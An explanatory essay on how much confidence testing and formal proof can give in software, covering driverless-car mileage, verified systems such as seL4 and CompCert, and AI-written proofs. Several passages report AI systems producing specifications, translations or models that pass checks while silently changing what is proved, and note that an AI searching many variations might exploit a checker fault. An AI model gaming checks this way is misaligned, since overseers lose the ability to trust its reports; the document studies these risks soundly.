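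Suppose an assessor thinks a program is equally likely to meet or miss its target failure rate, and puts the chance at 1% that the test equipment would overlook the program's failures. Even an enormous number of tests with no observed failures can't rule out the possibility that the program misses its target and the equipment is overlooking the failures. The assessor's confidence that the program meets its target therefore levels off at about 99%, and raising it further requires examining the equipment.

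Realistic inputs are just as important. Daniels and Tudor cite software that had worked on the Ariane 4 rocket but failed on Ariane 5 because the new rocket flew differently. Simulating a billion Ariane 4 launches would not have revealed the problem.

Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a limit on how low a failure probability can be demonstrated, though other writers often cite them as having shown that nobody can demonstrate one below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000 demands. Their 1993 paper did mention British nuclear guidance under which assessors could never assume better than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software, but that was the regulator's rule. They argued that each amount and kind of evidence supports a certain claim with a certain confidence, and that readers can judge whether they can obtain enough of it. They call it "absurd" to apply the same limits to every system.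 A protection system with a few lines of code and no operating system may support a much stronger claim than an air traffic control network.

### When tests resemble each other

The calculations so far assume that tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the probability of failure in the next. This is reasonable for rare demands if the system and its surroundings reset between them. It is less reasonable for an aircraft's sensor readings, which barely change from one moment to the next. Readings that trigger a fault tend to occur in clusters with long gaps between them, so a million readings from one calm flight are much weaker evidence than a million from different flights.

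Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, worked out the lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's initial beliefs when the assessor is slightly unsure that tests are independent. Their model has one parameter for the probability of failure on a demand and another for the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another.

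One of their assessors is initially 63% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. The table applies their formula to this case. The last column shows the worst case given a 5% chance that successes and failures cluster.

| Demands without failure | Confidence if tests are certainly independent | Lowest confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
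| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

With the doubt included, confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, even though the system never fails. A system that failed once in 100,000 demands would easily meet the target, but it would almost certainly have failed at some point in a million independent demands. So either the system is far better than that, or something about the tests stopped failures from showing. At the start, this assessor gave only a 1% chance that the system failed less than once in a million demands, and a 5% chance that the tests were clustered. As the failure-free record grows, clustering becomes the more probable explanation because it had the higher initial probability.

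Salako and Zhao suggest that this could happen in practice because the tests are too easy or because a faulty oracle misses failures. An assessor can investigate both, for example by planting known faults in the program and seeing whether the tests catch them. The fall is a worst case, since the calculation assigns the whole 5% doubt to systems that miss the target. It also depends on an initial belief that rules out a failure probability of exactly zero. In Salako and Zhao's preliminary results, some initial confidence that the software has no faults brings the two calculations much closer together.

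### When the record leaves out the kind of failure

Many failure logs record only that something went wrong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how the missing detail affects an assessment. Its example is a monitor in a driverless car that repeatedly decides whether to allow a planned manoeuvre or intervene. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening unnecessarily.

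The assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor fails less than about once in nine billion decisions. As long as the monitor never fails, the number of decisions needed to raise that confidence to 95% is the same whether or not the log would have recorded the kind of failure.

After one failure, the number of further clean decisions needed to restore 95% confidence depends heavily on whether the log records the kind of failure. Suppose the failure comes after about 900 billion clean decisions. If the log does not record its kind, the calculation requires roughly another 10 billion. If the log does record it, the number depends on what the assessor believes about good monitors. An assessor who believes that even a good monitor occasionally makes both kinds of error needs about a thousand times as many. If the assessor cannot rule out that good monitors never make this kind of error, no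 number is enough.

Suppose every monitor good enough to meet the target sometimes intervenes without need but never misses a danger. One missed danger would then prove that this monitor is not good enough. An assessor who knows only that "a failure" occurred cannot draw that conclusion, and regains confidence too easily. The calculation takes the worst case only after discarding the most damaging detail, the kind of failure, so it is less cautious than it looks. When the kinds of failure are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible combination and using the lowest.

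### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good test of these ideas because researchers worked out in advance how much driving would be needed to show that they were safe. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock compared them with American drivers, whose crashes in 2013 caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. They applied the formula for failure-free operation, using miles instead of hours, and also calculated the distances needed when failures occur. All the figures below are for 95% confidence.

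| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if there are no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate lower than the human one, if it really is 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

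A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test driving alone before selling them.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for the areas where its cars drive most. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,000. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the figures imply about three, where human drivers would have had nearly 60.

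Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison depends on the human benchmark. Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for crashes that weren't reported to the police, using a national estimate that may not fit every city. It didn't adjust the human rate of serious injuries, which if anything makes its cars look worse in that comparison.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles do not show whether its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The company's main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, and at the 2013 national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance. Even if there had been no deaths, the mileage would fall just short of what is needed for 95% confidence that the cars' rate was no higher than the national one. With one death, the cars would need about 435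 million miles for the same confidence. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads. If human drivers cause fewer deaths per mile on the streets where Waymo operates, the company needs more miles to show that its cars are at least as safe.

The record also does not carry over to other places. The human crash rate that Waymo uses as a benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco (6.71 injury crashes per million miles) as in Phoenix (1.95). Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. The record is also weak evidence about a rare fault that could affect every car at once, such as one triggered by a date or a lost network connection. For such a fault, 271 million miles driven by many separate cars count as only a few years of operation by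 one fleet.

### When the software changes

Waymo's total also covers several years in which its software changed, and an update can introduce new faults, just as a repair can. Under Daniels and Tudor's rule, any change restarts the count unless someone can justify why the old results still apply. Salako and Muhammad likewise limit their results to the periods between significant updates.

Restarting the count for each new software version matters much more for deaths than for injuries. According to Quartz, Waymo had passed 220 million miles by March 2026, so it had driven roughly 50 million in the previous three months. If one version had driven all of those, it would have had about 34 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate, compared with about 190 for human drivers. That version's miles alone would then be strong evidence that it has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But 50 million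 miles without a death would show only that its death rate was below about six per 100 million miles, and that limit is more than five times the national rate for human drivers.

A company can reuse some of the evidence from an older version if it has good reason to think the new version is at least as safe. Salako and Muhammad describe methods that combine the old version's driving record with the assessor's confidence in the improvement. That confidence has to be based on something other than the driving record, such as simulation or analysis of what changed.

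They also describe staged release, in which a company puts a new version in a few cars and expands the fleet as those cars accumulate miles without incident. This limits the harm from a bad update and can quickly detect a large rise in injury crashes. If a hundred cars drove around the clock at 25 miles an hour, about two weeks without an injury crash could show that the new version was no worse than human drivers on that measure. Showing the same for deaths would still take more than 12 years without one.

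## Can a mathematical proof make software free of faults?

Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries, but a mathematical proof can cover every allowed input, including one that would arise once in 5,000 years. In formal verification, engineers write a precise specification, prove that the program meets it, and have a computer check every step of the proof. If the specification rules out a kind of failure and everything the proof assumes is true, the program will never fail in that way.

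### What a proof establishes

The proof concerns a model of the program, which is a mathematical description of what its instructions do. If M(x) is what the model produces from input x, the theorem has this form:

for every allowed input x, M(x) satisfies the specification

Binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list, is a small example. The program keeps track of the lowest and highest positions where the item could be. It looks at the midpoint, discards the half that cannot contain the item, and repeats. The midpoint must always lie between the two ends, or the program might read outside the list. Whenever low ≤ high:

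2 × low ≤ low + high ≤ 2 × high

Dividing by two and rounding down gives low ≤ midpoint ≤ high. This argument covers every possible pair of positions, so nobody has to test any of them.

Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct in the book *Programming Pearls* (1986). Twenty years later Joshua Bloch reported that Bentley's program had a fault, and that Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had contained the same fault for about nine years. The program finds the midpoint of a range by adding the positions of its two ends and halving the sum. The proof treated positions as whole numbers of any size, but a standard Java integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If the ends are at 1.5 billion and 1.6 billion, their sum is too big and wraps round to a negative number, which makes the midpoint negative too.

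Bentley's reasoning was valid for a machine with unlimited integers. If his model had included the limit on integer size, he could not have proved the step from the sum to the midpoint, and trying to prove it would have exposed the fault. Calculating the midpoint as low + (high − low)/2 avoids the overflow because no intermediate result is larger than high.

Bentley argued on paper, but in formal verification a program called a proof checker checks the proof. The proof is written in a formal language such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, and the checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that an AI can write the proof even if it often makes things up, because the checker will reject any invalid attempt.

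A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes to be correct, including the checker, the model of the hardware and the specification. If any of these is wrong, the program may fail despite the proof.

### Why there is no checker for all programs

In 1953 Henry Rice published a theorem about properties of what programs do. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. People sometimes cite the theorem as showing that nobody can prove software correct.

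No checker can always tell whether a program will ever delete a certain file. If one existed, we could take any program P that leaves the file alone and write a new program that runs P to the end and then deletes the file. The new program deletes the file only if P finishes, so the checker could tell us whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

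The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about a particular program. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops never deletes the file. Developers can also avoid code that is hard to reason about. The Rust compiler similarly rejects code that it cannot verify as memory-safe, even if some of that code would have been harmless.

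A proof checker cannot verify every correct program. For example, a program might search for a contradiction in the axioms the checker uses and delete a file if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program never deletes the file, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove this from those axioms. Developers of flight control computers do not need to write programs like this.

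### Two landmark proofs

The practical obstacle to proving software correct was the expense. The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that seL4's 8,700 lines of C do what the specification requires for every input.

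The team connected the code to the specification in stages. An abstract specification describes what each operation should achieve, and a more detailed one describes how. They proved that the detailed version permits everything the C code can do, and that the abstract version permits everything the detailed one does. The code therefore never reads memory outside its bounds and never gets stuck in an endless loop. Testing and student projects had turned up 16 faults in the C code, and the proof work turned up another 144.

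According to Kleppmann, the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or half a person-day and 23 lines of proof for every line of C. At that rate, a program of a million lines would have taken about 2,300 person-years. The proof relied on a C compiler, start-up code and assembly code that nobody had verified. In 2013 Thomas Sewell and colleagues removed the need to trust the compiler by proving that the compiled machine code matched the C.

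Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed CompCert, a C compiler that was proved correct once, rather than separately for each program it compiles. It translates a program through a series of intermediate languages, and they proved that each of the main translations preserves the program's behaviour. Together, these proofs show that the machine code does only what the source program allows. The guarantee doesn't apply if the source program does something that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. CompCert also preserves any mistakes in the source program's logic.

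### Where auditors found faults in verified software

Researchers have used ordinary testing and code review to look for faults in verified software. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues ran randomly generated C programs through 11 compilers, including the verified compiler CompCert. They reported more than 325 previously unknown faults, and every compiler silently produced wrong code at least once. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three verified systems for keeping copies of data consistent across several computers, and found 16 faults.

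*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a more recent audit of lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library. AI agents wrote lean-zip and proved it correct in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. In the audit, a Claude agent attacked the code with its theorems and documentation removed, so that the agent would not know the code was verified. The agent ran the code on more than 105 million generated inputs.

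| Software | Faults found in the proved parts | Where the other faults lay |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | None in the optimisation stages | The unverified part that reads source code; the model of the PowerPC processor |
| IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi | None in the protocols that keep the copies consistent | 11 in code connecting the systems to networks, disks and clients; 3 in specifications; 2 in verification tools |
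| lean-zip | No memory errors | 1 in Lean's runtime, which supports every Lean program; 1 in a file reader without proofs |

The PowerPC fault resembles Bentley's. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but CompCert's model of the processor left out that limit, so the compiler could give the instruction a number that did not fit. After CompCert's developers repaired the faults, Yang and colleagues tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong code.

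The fault in Lean's runtime was another overflow. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes of memory. The agent built a 156-byte file whose header gave the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number the machine could represent. Adding 24 made the total wrap round to 23, so the program reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into them.

These audits cover only a few systems, and they may have missed faults. But the researchers used methods that had found hundreds of faults in comparable unverified software. Yang's team tested the proved and unproved compilers in much the same way, so the difference in their results is good evidence that proofs remove faults from the parts they cover.

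### Proofs for ordinary software

In 2026 AI made proofs practical for software whose developers had never planned for them. Anthropic and a company called Theorem produced the proofs for 123 open-source libraries mentioned earlier. They started with OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing such libraries. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes generated inputs to some of a library's functions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 of these programs that no input under 64 MB can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of them.

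OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the total length of the proofs as about 180 million lines, around 900 times the length of seL4's original proof. It gives the length of the proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions as about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. The work took a few weeks. But proving that a program never crashes is much weaker than proving functional correctness, because a program that ignored its input and immediately stopped would also never crash.

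A proof cannot succeed while the program can still crash, so Claude found and patched hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some of the proofs therefore apply to repaired code, and a user who installs an unrepaired copy does not get the guarantee. Anthropic also published specifications for programs it could not prove.

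The proofs cover single-threaded programs with all their library code built in, running under a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load shared library code when the program starts. The repairs help those users too, since many faults in the source code affect every processor, but the theorem does not cover the machine code on their computers.

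In October 2026 the security companies Zellic and V12 released a proof for x86, the processor family in most laptops and servers. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* why this is harder than working in Anthropic's RISC-V setting. Programs on Linux usually rely on a library called glibc, which runs a lot of code before the program itself starts. The glibc routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version for the processor the team chose. The equivalent routine in the RISC-V setting has 14 instructions and four jumps.

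The proof covers one program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The theorem allows a crash during start-up, but every run that reaches the main part of the program ends in a specified way. The proof assumes a particular processor model, that Linux grants every request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. Like Anthropic, the team reasoned about the compiled machine code, so a fault in the compiler cannot invalidate the result.

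Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code system also writes proofs about compiled code, and a separate program checks those proofs, according to TWiT.tv's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026).

Cryptographic code is especially suited to proofs of full functional correctness, because published standards already define the right answers. Apple has released proofs that its implementations of two quantum-resistant algorithms follow the official standards. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that verified two existing libraries without changing their executable code. A full functional proof took 11.4 hours and about $467 in model fees, after people had supplied the top-level specifications and a set of trusted mathematical facts. For one library, the proof covers the portable version but not the faster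 versions that use special processor instructions.

### Proving the wrong statement

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in what people choose to prove. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original. Two programs that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, without compressing anything. The theorem is therefore useful only alongside others, such as those about the compressed format.

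Even a simple component requires many choices before anyone can prove anything about it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of a queue that several parts of a program share. Somebody has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether to allow for the computer running out of memory, and which operations can interrupt each other. If an AI writes the specification, the model and the proof, and nobody reviews the first two, a valid proof may establish very little about the program.

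FaithformBench, a 2026 benchmark by Cornish and colleagues, tests whether AI systems translate mathematical statements faithfully into formal language, including false ones. One false statement is that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. A system called Kimina translated the statement but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the translated statement could be proved even though the original is false.

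Every specially trained translator in the study made silent changes of this kind, and those that were best at translating correct statements made them most often. Tolmach and Klaus also cite an AI agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics passed Lean's checks 89.5% of the time but were faithful only 60.5%. In another study, AI-written program specifications accepted wrong outputs, rejected correct ones or left out assumptions about the input. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

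Engineers can catch some of these mistakes with little effort. They can look for an example that satisfies all the assumptions, which would have exposed the problem with 3^x = 5. They can also break the program on purpose and rerun the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification is too weak to rule out that fault.

The model can also be wrong. SysMoBench measures how well AI systems describe eleven real programs in TLA+, a language for modelling systems with many interacting parts. In an article for the operating systems research society SIGOPS, the benchmark's team describes asking Claude to model Etcd, a database that uses a protocol called Raft to keep several copies of its data in agreement. The result looked polished, but it was essentially the specification from the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd's code.

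In another case, the program ZooKeeper replaces a computer's old vote when a new one arrives, but the AI-written model of it kept both, so the model can reach states that the real program never enters. Leading AI models scored nearly 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on matching the behaviour of the real code.

The same team's agent, Specula, has since beaten that average. It works through a program's code before modelling it, and it gets full marks on the current tasks. But those marks come from comparing the model with recordings of the real program, and a recording contains only what happened in that run. In one case, a lock operation never occurred in the recording, so the benchmark could not check it. A proof about a model matched to the code in this way therefore depends partly on testing. Proofs about machine code avoid this step because they start from the actual program, but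 they still need an accurate model of the processor.

Testing can also provide evidence about a specification. OpenNET reports that Anthropic used AI to write an interpreter for part of the Python language and to prove that it matched a formal description of how Python behaves. The team then compared it with the standard interpreter on 1.7 million random programs. The two agreed on 99.95%, and the differences were edge cases the team already knew about. By the earlier rule for clean records, finding no unexpected differences gives 95% confidence that they occur in no more than about two per million programs of this kind.

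### Requirements that were wrong from the start

The flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX met its requirements, as the A320's software had at Warsaw. Boeing had added a function called MCAS to push the nose down if it rose too steeply. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. In two crashes that killed 346 people in total, that sensor gave a false high reading. Each time the pilots countered MCAS, it waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again.

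Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested this assumption with all the alarms a failed sensor could set off at the same time.

A proof would have shown that MCAS met its requirements. It would have failed only if somebody had added a stronger requirement, such as that one false sensor reading must never move the nose further than the pilots can correct. Boeing's redesign came close to meeting that requirement. It compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

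If Rushby is right that essentially all failures of flight software come from improper requirements, proving that the code meets its requirements would have prevented very few of them. Such a proof is far more useful for an XML library, where many dangerous faults are coding mistakes and "never write outside the buffer" is an obviously good requirement.

### Faults in the checker

A proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. Developers keep the essential part of a checker small so that people can examine it closely, but it may still have faults. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau et al., 2020) reported that people had found an average of one critical fault a year in Coq, a proof-checking program now called Rocq.

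In 2026 researchers at the security company Trail of Bits used a fault in Lean to produce a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic had formalised in 13 million lines. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that Lean's mathematical definition of one text operation gave an empty result for an extreme input, while the compiled version returned the whole text. Together, the two results implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement, including the theorem, can be proved from a contradiction.

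The fault was outside the checker's small core. The false proof worked only because it used an option that lets Lean accept results from compiled code, which means the compiler must be trusted too. A command that lists a proof's assumptions showed that the proof used this option. Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days.

A person writing a proof is unlikely to trigger a fault in the checker by accident, because a false step would have to hit exactly the case the checker gets wrong. An AI system that tries millions of variations until one passes might find such a case unintentionally. One remedy is to run the same proof through separately written checkers. Lean (2026) lists versions of its core in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and invites others to build more.

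### Hardware that departs from its model

A proof about machine code assumes that the processor carries out each instruction correctly. Some processors in large data centres sometimes produce wrong results without any error being raised, which engineers call silent data corruption. In 2021 Harish Dixit and colleagues at Meta described a processor that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, and files went missing as a result.

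In the same year, Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported finding a few defective processor cores in every several thousand machines. One made consistent errors in encryption. It could correctly decrypt data it had encrypted itself, but other machines decrypted the same data into gibberish. That core would have passed a test like the one lean-zip's theorem describes, in which the program undoes its own work and compares the result with the original.

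Radiation can also corrupt data in a working computer by flipping a bit from 0 to 1 or back. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly lost altitude, injuring several passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and about 6,000 aircraft needed a repair before they could return to normal service. On most of them, engineers restored an earlier version of the software, which suggests that software can make such corruption more or less dangerous.

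Engineers can include some hardware faults in the model. For example, they might prove that if any single bit flips, the program either gives the right answer or detects the error. The proof then no longer assumes perfect memory, but it doesn't cover two flips at once unless they include that case too. The risk from the remaining hardware faults is easier to estimate than the risk of a missing requirement, because engineers can measure how often bits flip or processors miscalculate but can't look up how often a specification omits something important.

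### Can anyone prove anything about a physical machine?

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis started a dispute among computer scientists and philosophers about whether program verification made sense at all. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, they argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result elsewhere. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull, so those proofs would not deserve the same trust.

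They were right that few people would read such proofs, and nobody will read 180 million lines of Rocq. But a checker can find invalid steps for the reader, and thousands of people use and examine the checker. Their objection still applies to specifications, which are short enough to read and which a checker cannot compare with what people want. An AI-written specification that no person has discussed or used lacks the scrutiny they thought essential.

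James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish facts about an abstract machine, but a running program is a physical process, and we can learn how physical things behave only by observing them. He concluded that no proof could guarantee a program's performance. Many computer scientists reacted angrily, partly because they thought verification researchers had never claimed otherwise.

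Fetzer's distinction is correct, as the defective processors illustrate. A proof can't give certainty about a physical computer, just as mathematics on a model can't give certainty about a bridge. But that doesn't make a proof weak evidence. Engineers have to test how a processor behaves, but they can test it once and rely on the results for many programs. A proof then replaces separate doubts about how a program handles each input with fewer doubts about its trusted base.

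Better tools do less to answer Brian Cantwell Smith's argument in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). Smith began with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. Its radar had detected the rising moon. People dismissed the alarm partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

According to Smith, proving a program "correct" shows only that it agrees with a specification. The program and the specification both depend on somebody's simplified model of the world, and we have no mathematical theory for determining whether that model includes everything that matters. The designers of a missile detector could have proved that it reported every large object rising over the horizon, but it would still have raised a false alarm when the moon rose.

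The 737 MAX had the same problem, and writing proofs faster would not have solved it. Designers can reduce the risk of missing requirements by recording past accidents, testing in realistic conditions and asking outsiders to look for gaps. How much these steps reduce it is a matter of judgement, so anyone predicting years of safe operation from a proof has to estimate the chance that its specification left something out.

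## What does high confidence that software has no faults allow us to predict?

Suppose an engineer has proved and reviewed a program and is 90% confident that it has no fault that could cause a dangerous failure. A program without such a fault will never fail dangerously, so the engineer can be at least 90% confident that this one will run for a century without a dangerous failure. No feasible amount of testing alone could support that confidence. Several researchers, many of them at City University in London, have built a theory of certification on this reasoning.

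### What reviews and proofs are evidence for

Under aviation's software levels, more checking is supposed to justify a belief that software fails less often, which Rushby called a conundrum. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) observed that, in their experience, people who build or approve life-critical software instead expect an extra check to raise the chance that it has no dangerous defects at all. Littlewood and Strigini likewise regard good practice as evidence that a program may be fault-free, not that it meets a particular failure rate.

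On this view, every level has the same aim, and a higher level gives more confidence that the developers achieved it. Rushby and colleagues argue that this is the first scientific explanation of how aviation certification works. It also fits the FAA's qualitative standard that nobody should anticipate a catastrophic condition in the life of an aircraft type. An assessor who is 91% confident that the software cannot cause such a condition can put the chance that it never will at at least 91%, without estimating a failure rate.

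### The survival formula

Let *p* be the probability that a program has no relevant faults, and *q* the probability that it fails on each demand if it has some. A demand might be one flight or one call on a reactor's protection system. A fault-free program survives any number of demands. A faulty one survives *n* independent demands with probability (1 − q)^n. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the chance of surviving *n* demands:

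p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is one in a thousand, the chance of no failure is 99% for 100 demands, 94% for 1,000 and 90% for 10,000. It never falls below 90%, however many demands there are, because the first term does not depend on *n*.

The floor doesn't depend on whether demands are independent or on how often each kind of demand occurs. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that a claim of fault-freeness can therefore still apply when a program is put to a new use, as long as the range of demands and the correct responses stay the same.

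Bertolino and Strigini compared three systems with very different workloads. The last column shows how rarely each must fail to have a 90% chance of completing its working life without a failure.

| System | Demands over its life | Highest acceptable failure probability per demand |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system, 30 years | 60 | 1 in 570 |
| Airliner type, 400 aircraft for 30 years | 3.6 million flights | 1 in 34 million |
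| Car model, 1 million cars for 10 years | 3 billion trips | 1 in 28 billion |

Testers can easily support the reactor figure, but not the car figure. Confidence of 90% in fault-freeness would be enough for all three.

A 90% chance that a program has no faults would not satisfy most regulators, because it doesn't limit how unreliable the program might be in the other 10% of cases. Bertolino and Strigini mention early Space Shuttle software with a fault that had more than a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a synchronisation error at start-up. Ariane 5's guidance software had a fault that was certain to destroy the rocket. A single realistic test would have exposed the Ariane fault, and a few hundred would probably have exposed the Shuttle's, so some testing is valuable even when we are highly confident that a program has no faults.

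### The worst case

After *r* demands without failure, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of surviving *n* more:

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(r+n)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^r]

The assessor doesn't know *q*, but Strigini and Povyakalo showed that there is a worst value, which lies between the extremes. A faulty program with a very high *q* would almost certainly have failed already, and one with a very low *q* would probably survive the next *n* demands too.

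Take the case where *n* equals *r*, and write *x* for (1 − q)^r, the chance that a faulty program gets through the first *r* demands. The probability of surviving *r* more is then:

[p + (1 − p)x²] / [p + (1 − p)x]

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − p)x² + 2px − p = 0, so the minimum is at x = √p / (1 + √p). Putting this back gives a survival probability of 2√p / (1 + √p). When *p* is 0.9, *x* is 0.487 and the result is:

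(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.237) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.487) = 0.974

A system with this *p* that has run for a year without failing therefore has at least a 97.4% chance of getting through another year of the same use. An assessor starting from near ignorance could give it only an even chance. The table applies the same calculation to shorter and longer predictions.

| Future demands compared with past ones | From near ignorance | p = 50% | p = 90% | p = 99% |
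|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth as many | 91% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| The same number | 50% | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 10 times as many | 9% | 59.6% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| 100 times as many | 1% | 51.6% | 90.5% | 99.1% |

In the bottom row, the predictions are barely above *p*. A record adds little to a forecast a hundred times its own length.

### Extending confidence in stages

Aircraft makers face this problem when they certify a new type. Rushby and colleagues note that by 2014 the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, while flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000. They argue that certifiers initially need enough confidence for only perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than for the whole life of the type. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports a prediction for the next six months with a larger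 fleet.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how fast a fleet can expand in this way. If *p* is 92%, a record without failures gives 95% confidence of no failure over five times as many further demands. A thousand test flights without failure would give that confidence for the next 5,000, and the resulting 6,000 would give it for another 30,000. The total grows sixfold at each stage, so it would pass 62 million in the seventh.

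The chance of completing all seven stages is at least 92%, because a fault-free program completes every stage. Multiplying the 95% figures for the seven stages gives only 0.95⁷, or 70%, which is too low because each figure assumes a different worst value of *q*, and a real program has only one value.

A growing fleet uses up its allowance of flights faster. If aircraft enter service at a constant rate, the total number of flights grows with the square of time, so reaching six times as many flights takes √6, or 2.45, times as long. One year of operation without failure therefore supports about another year and a half of operation. Bishop and colleagues also consider a maker that quadruples production after five years. The period covered by the 95% confidence then drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes about three years to recover.

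They think the method could work for driverless vehicles with simple tasks, such as mine trucks, if a simple, thoroughly checked monitor can stop the vehicle. They do not claim that a self-driving car on public roads has a substantial chance of being fault-free. For complex systems, they suggest replacing "no faults" with a failure probability too low to matter over the period in question. Someone who is 90% confident that a system fails at most once in a billion demands can predict its survival over a million demands almost as well as someone who is 90% confident that it has no faults. Over a billion demands, however, the minimum chance of survival falls to about 33%.

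### Claiming only what the evidence supports

Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible value of *q* before testing starts, and hardly anyone can justify that much detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as a 90% chance of no faults. The calculation then updates every complete set of beliefs consistent with that statement, using the test results, and gives the least favourable answer, such as the 97.4% above.

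Filling in the missing beliefs with an assumption that seems cautious can make the prediction too optimistic. Suppose the assessor assumes that, if the program has faults, every value of *q* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A faulty program would then fail on half its demands on average. Programs that bad fail almost immediately, so a short clean run appears to rule out nearly all the faulty ones. With *p* at 0.9 and 1,000 clean demands, the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 is about 1 in 18,000 under this assumption, compared with 1 in 38 under the worst-case assumption about *q*.

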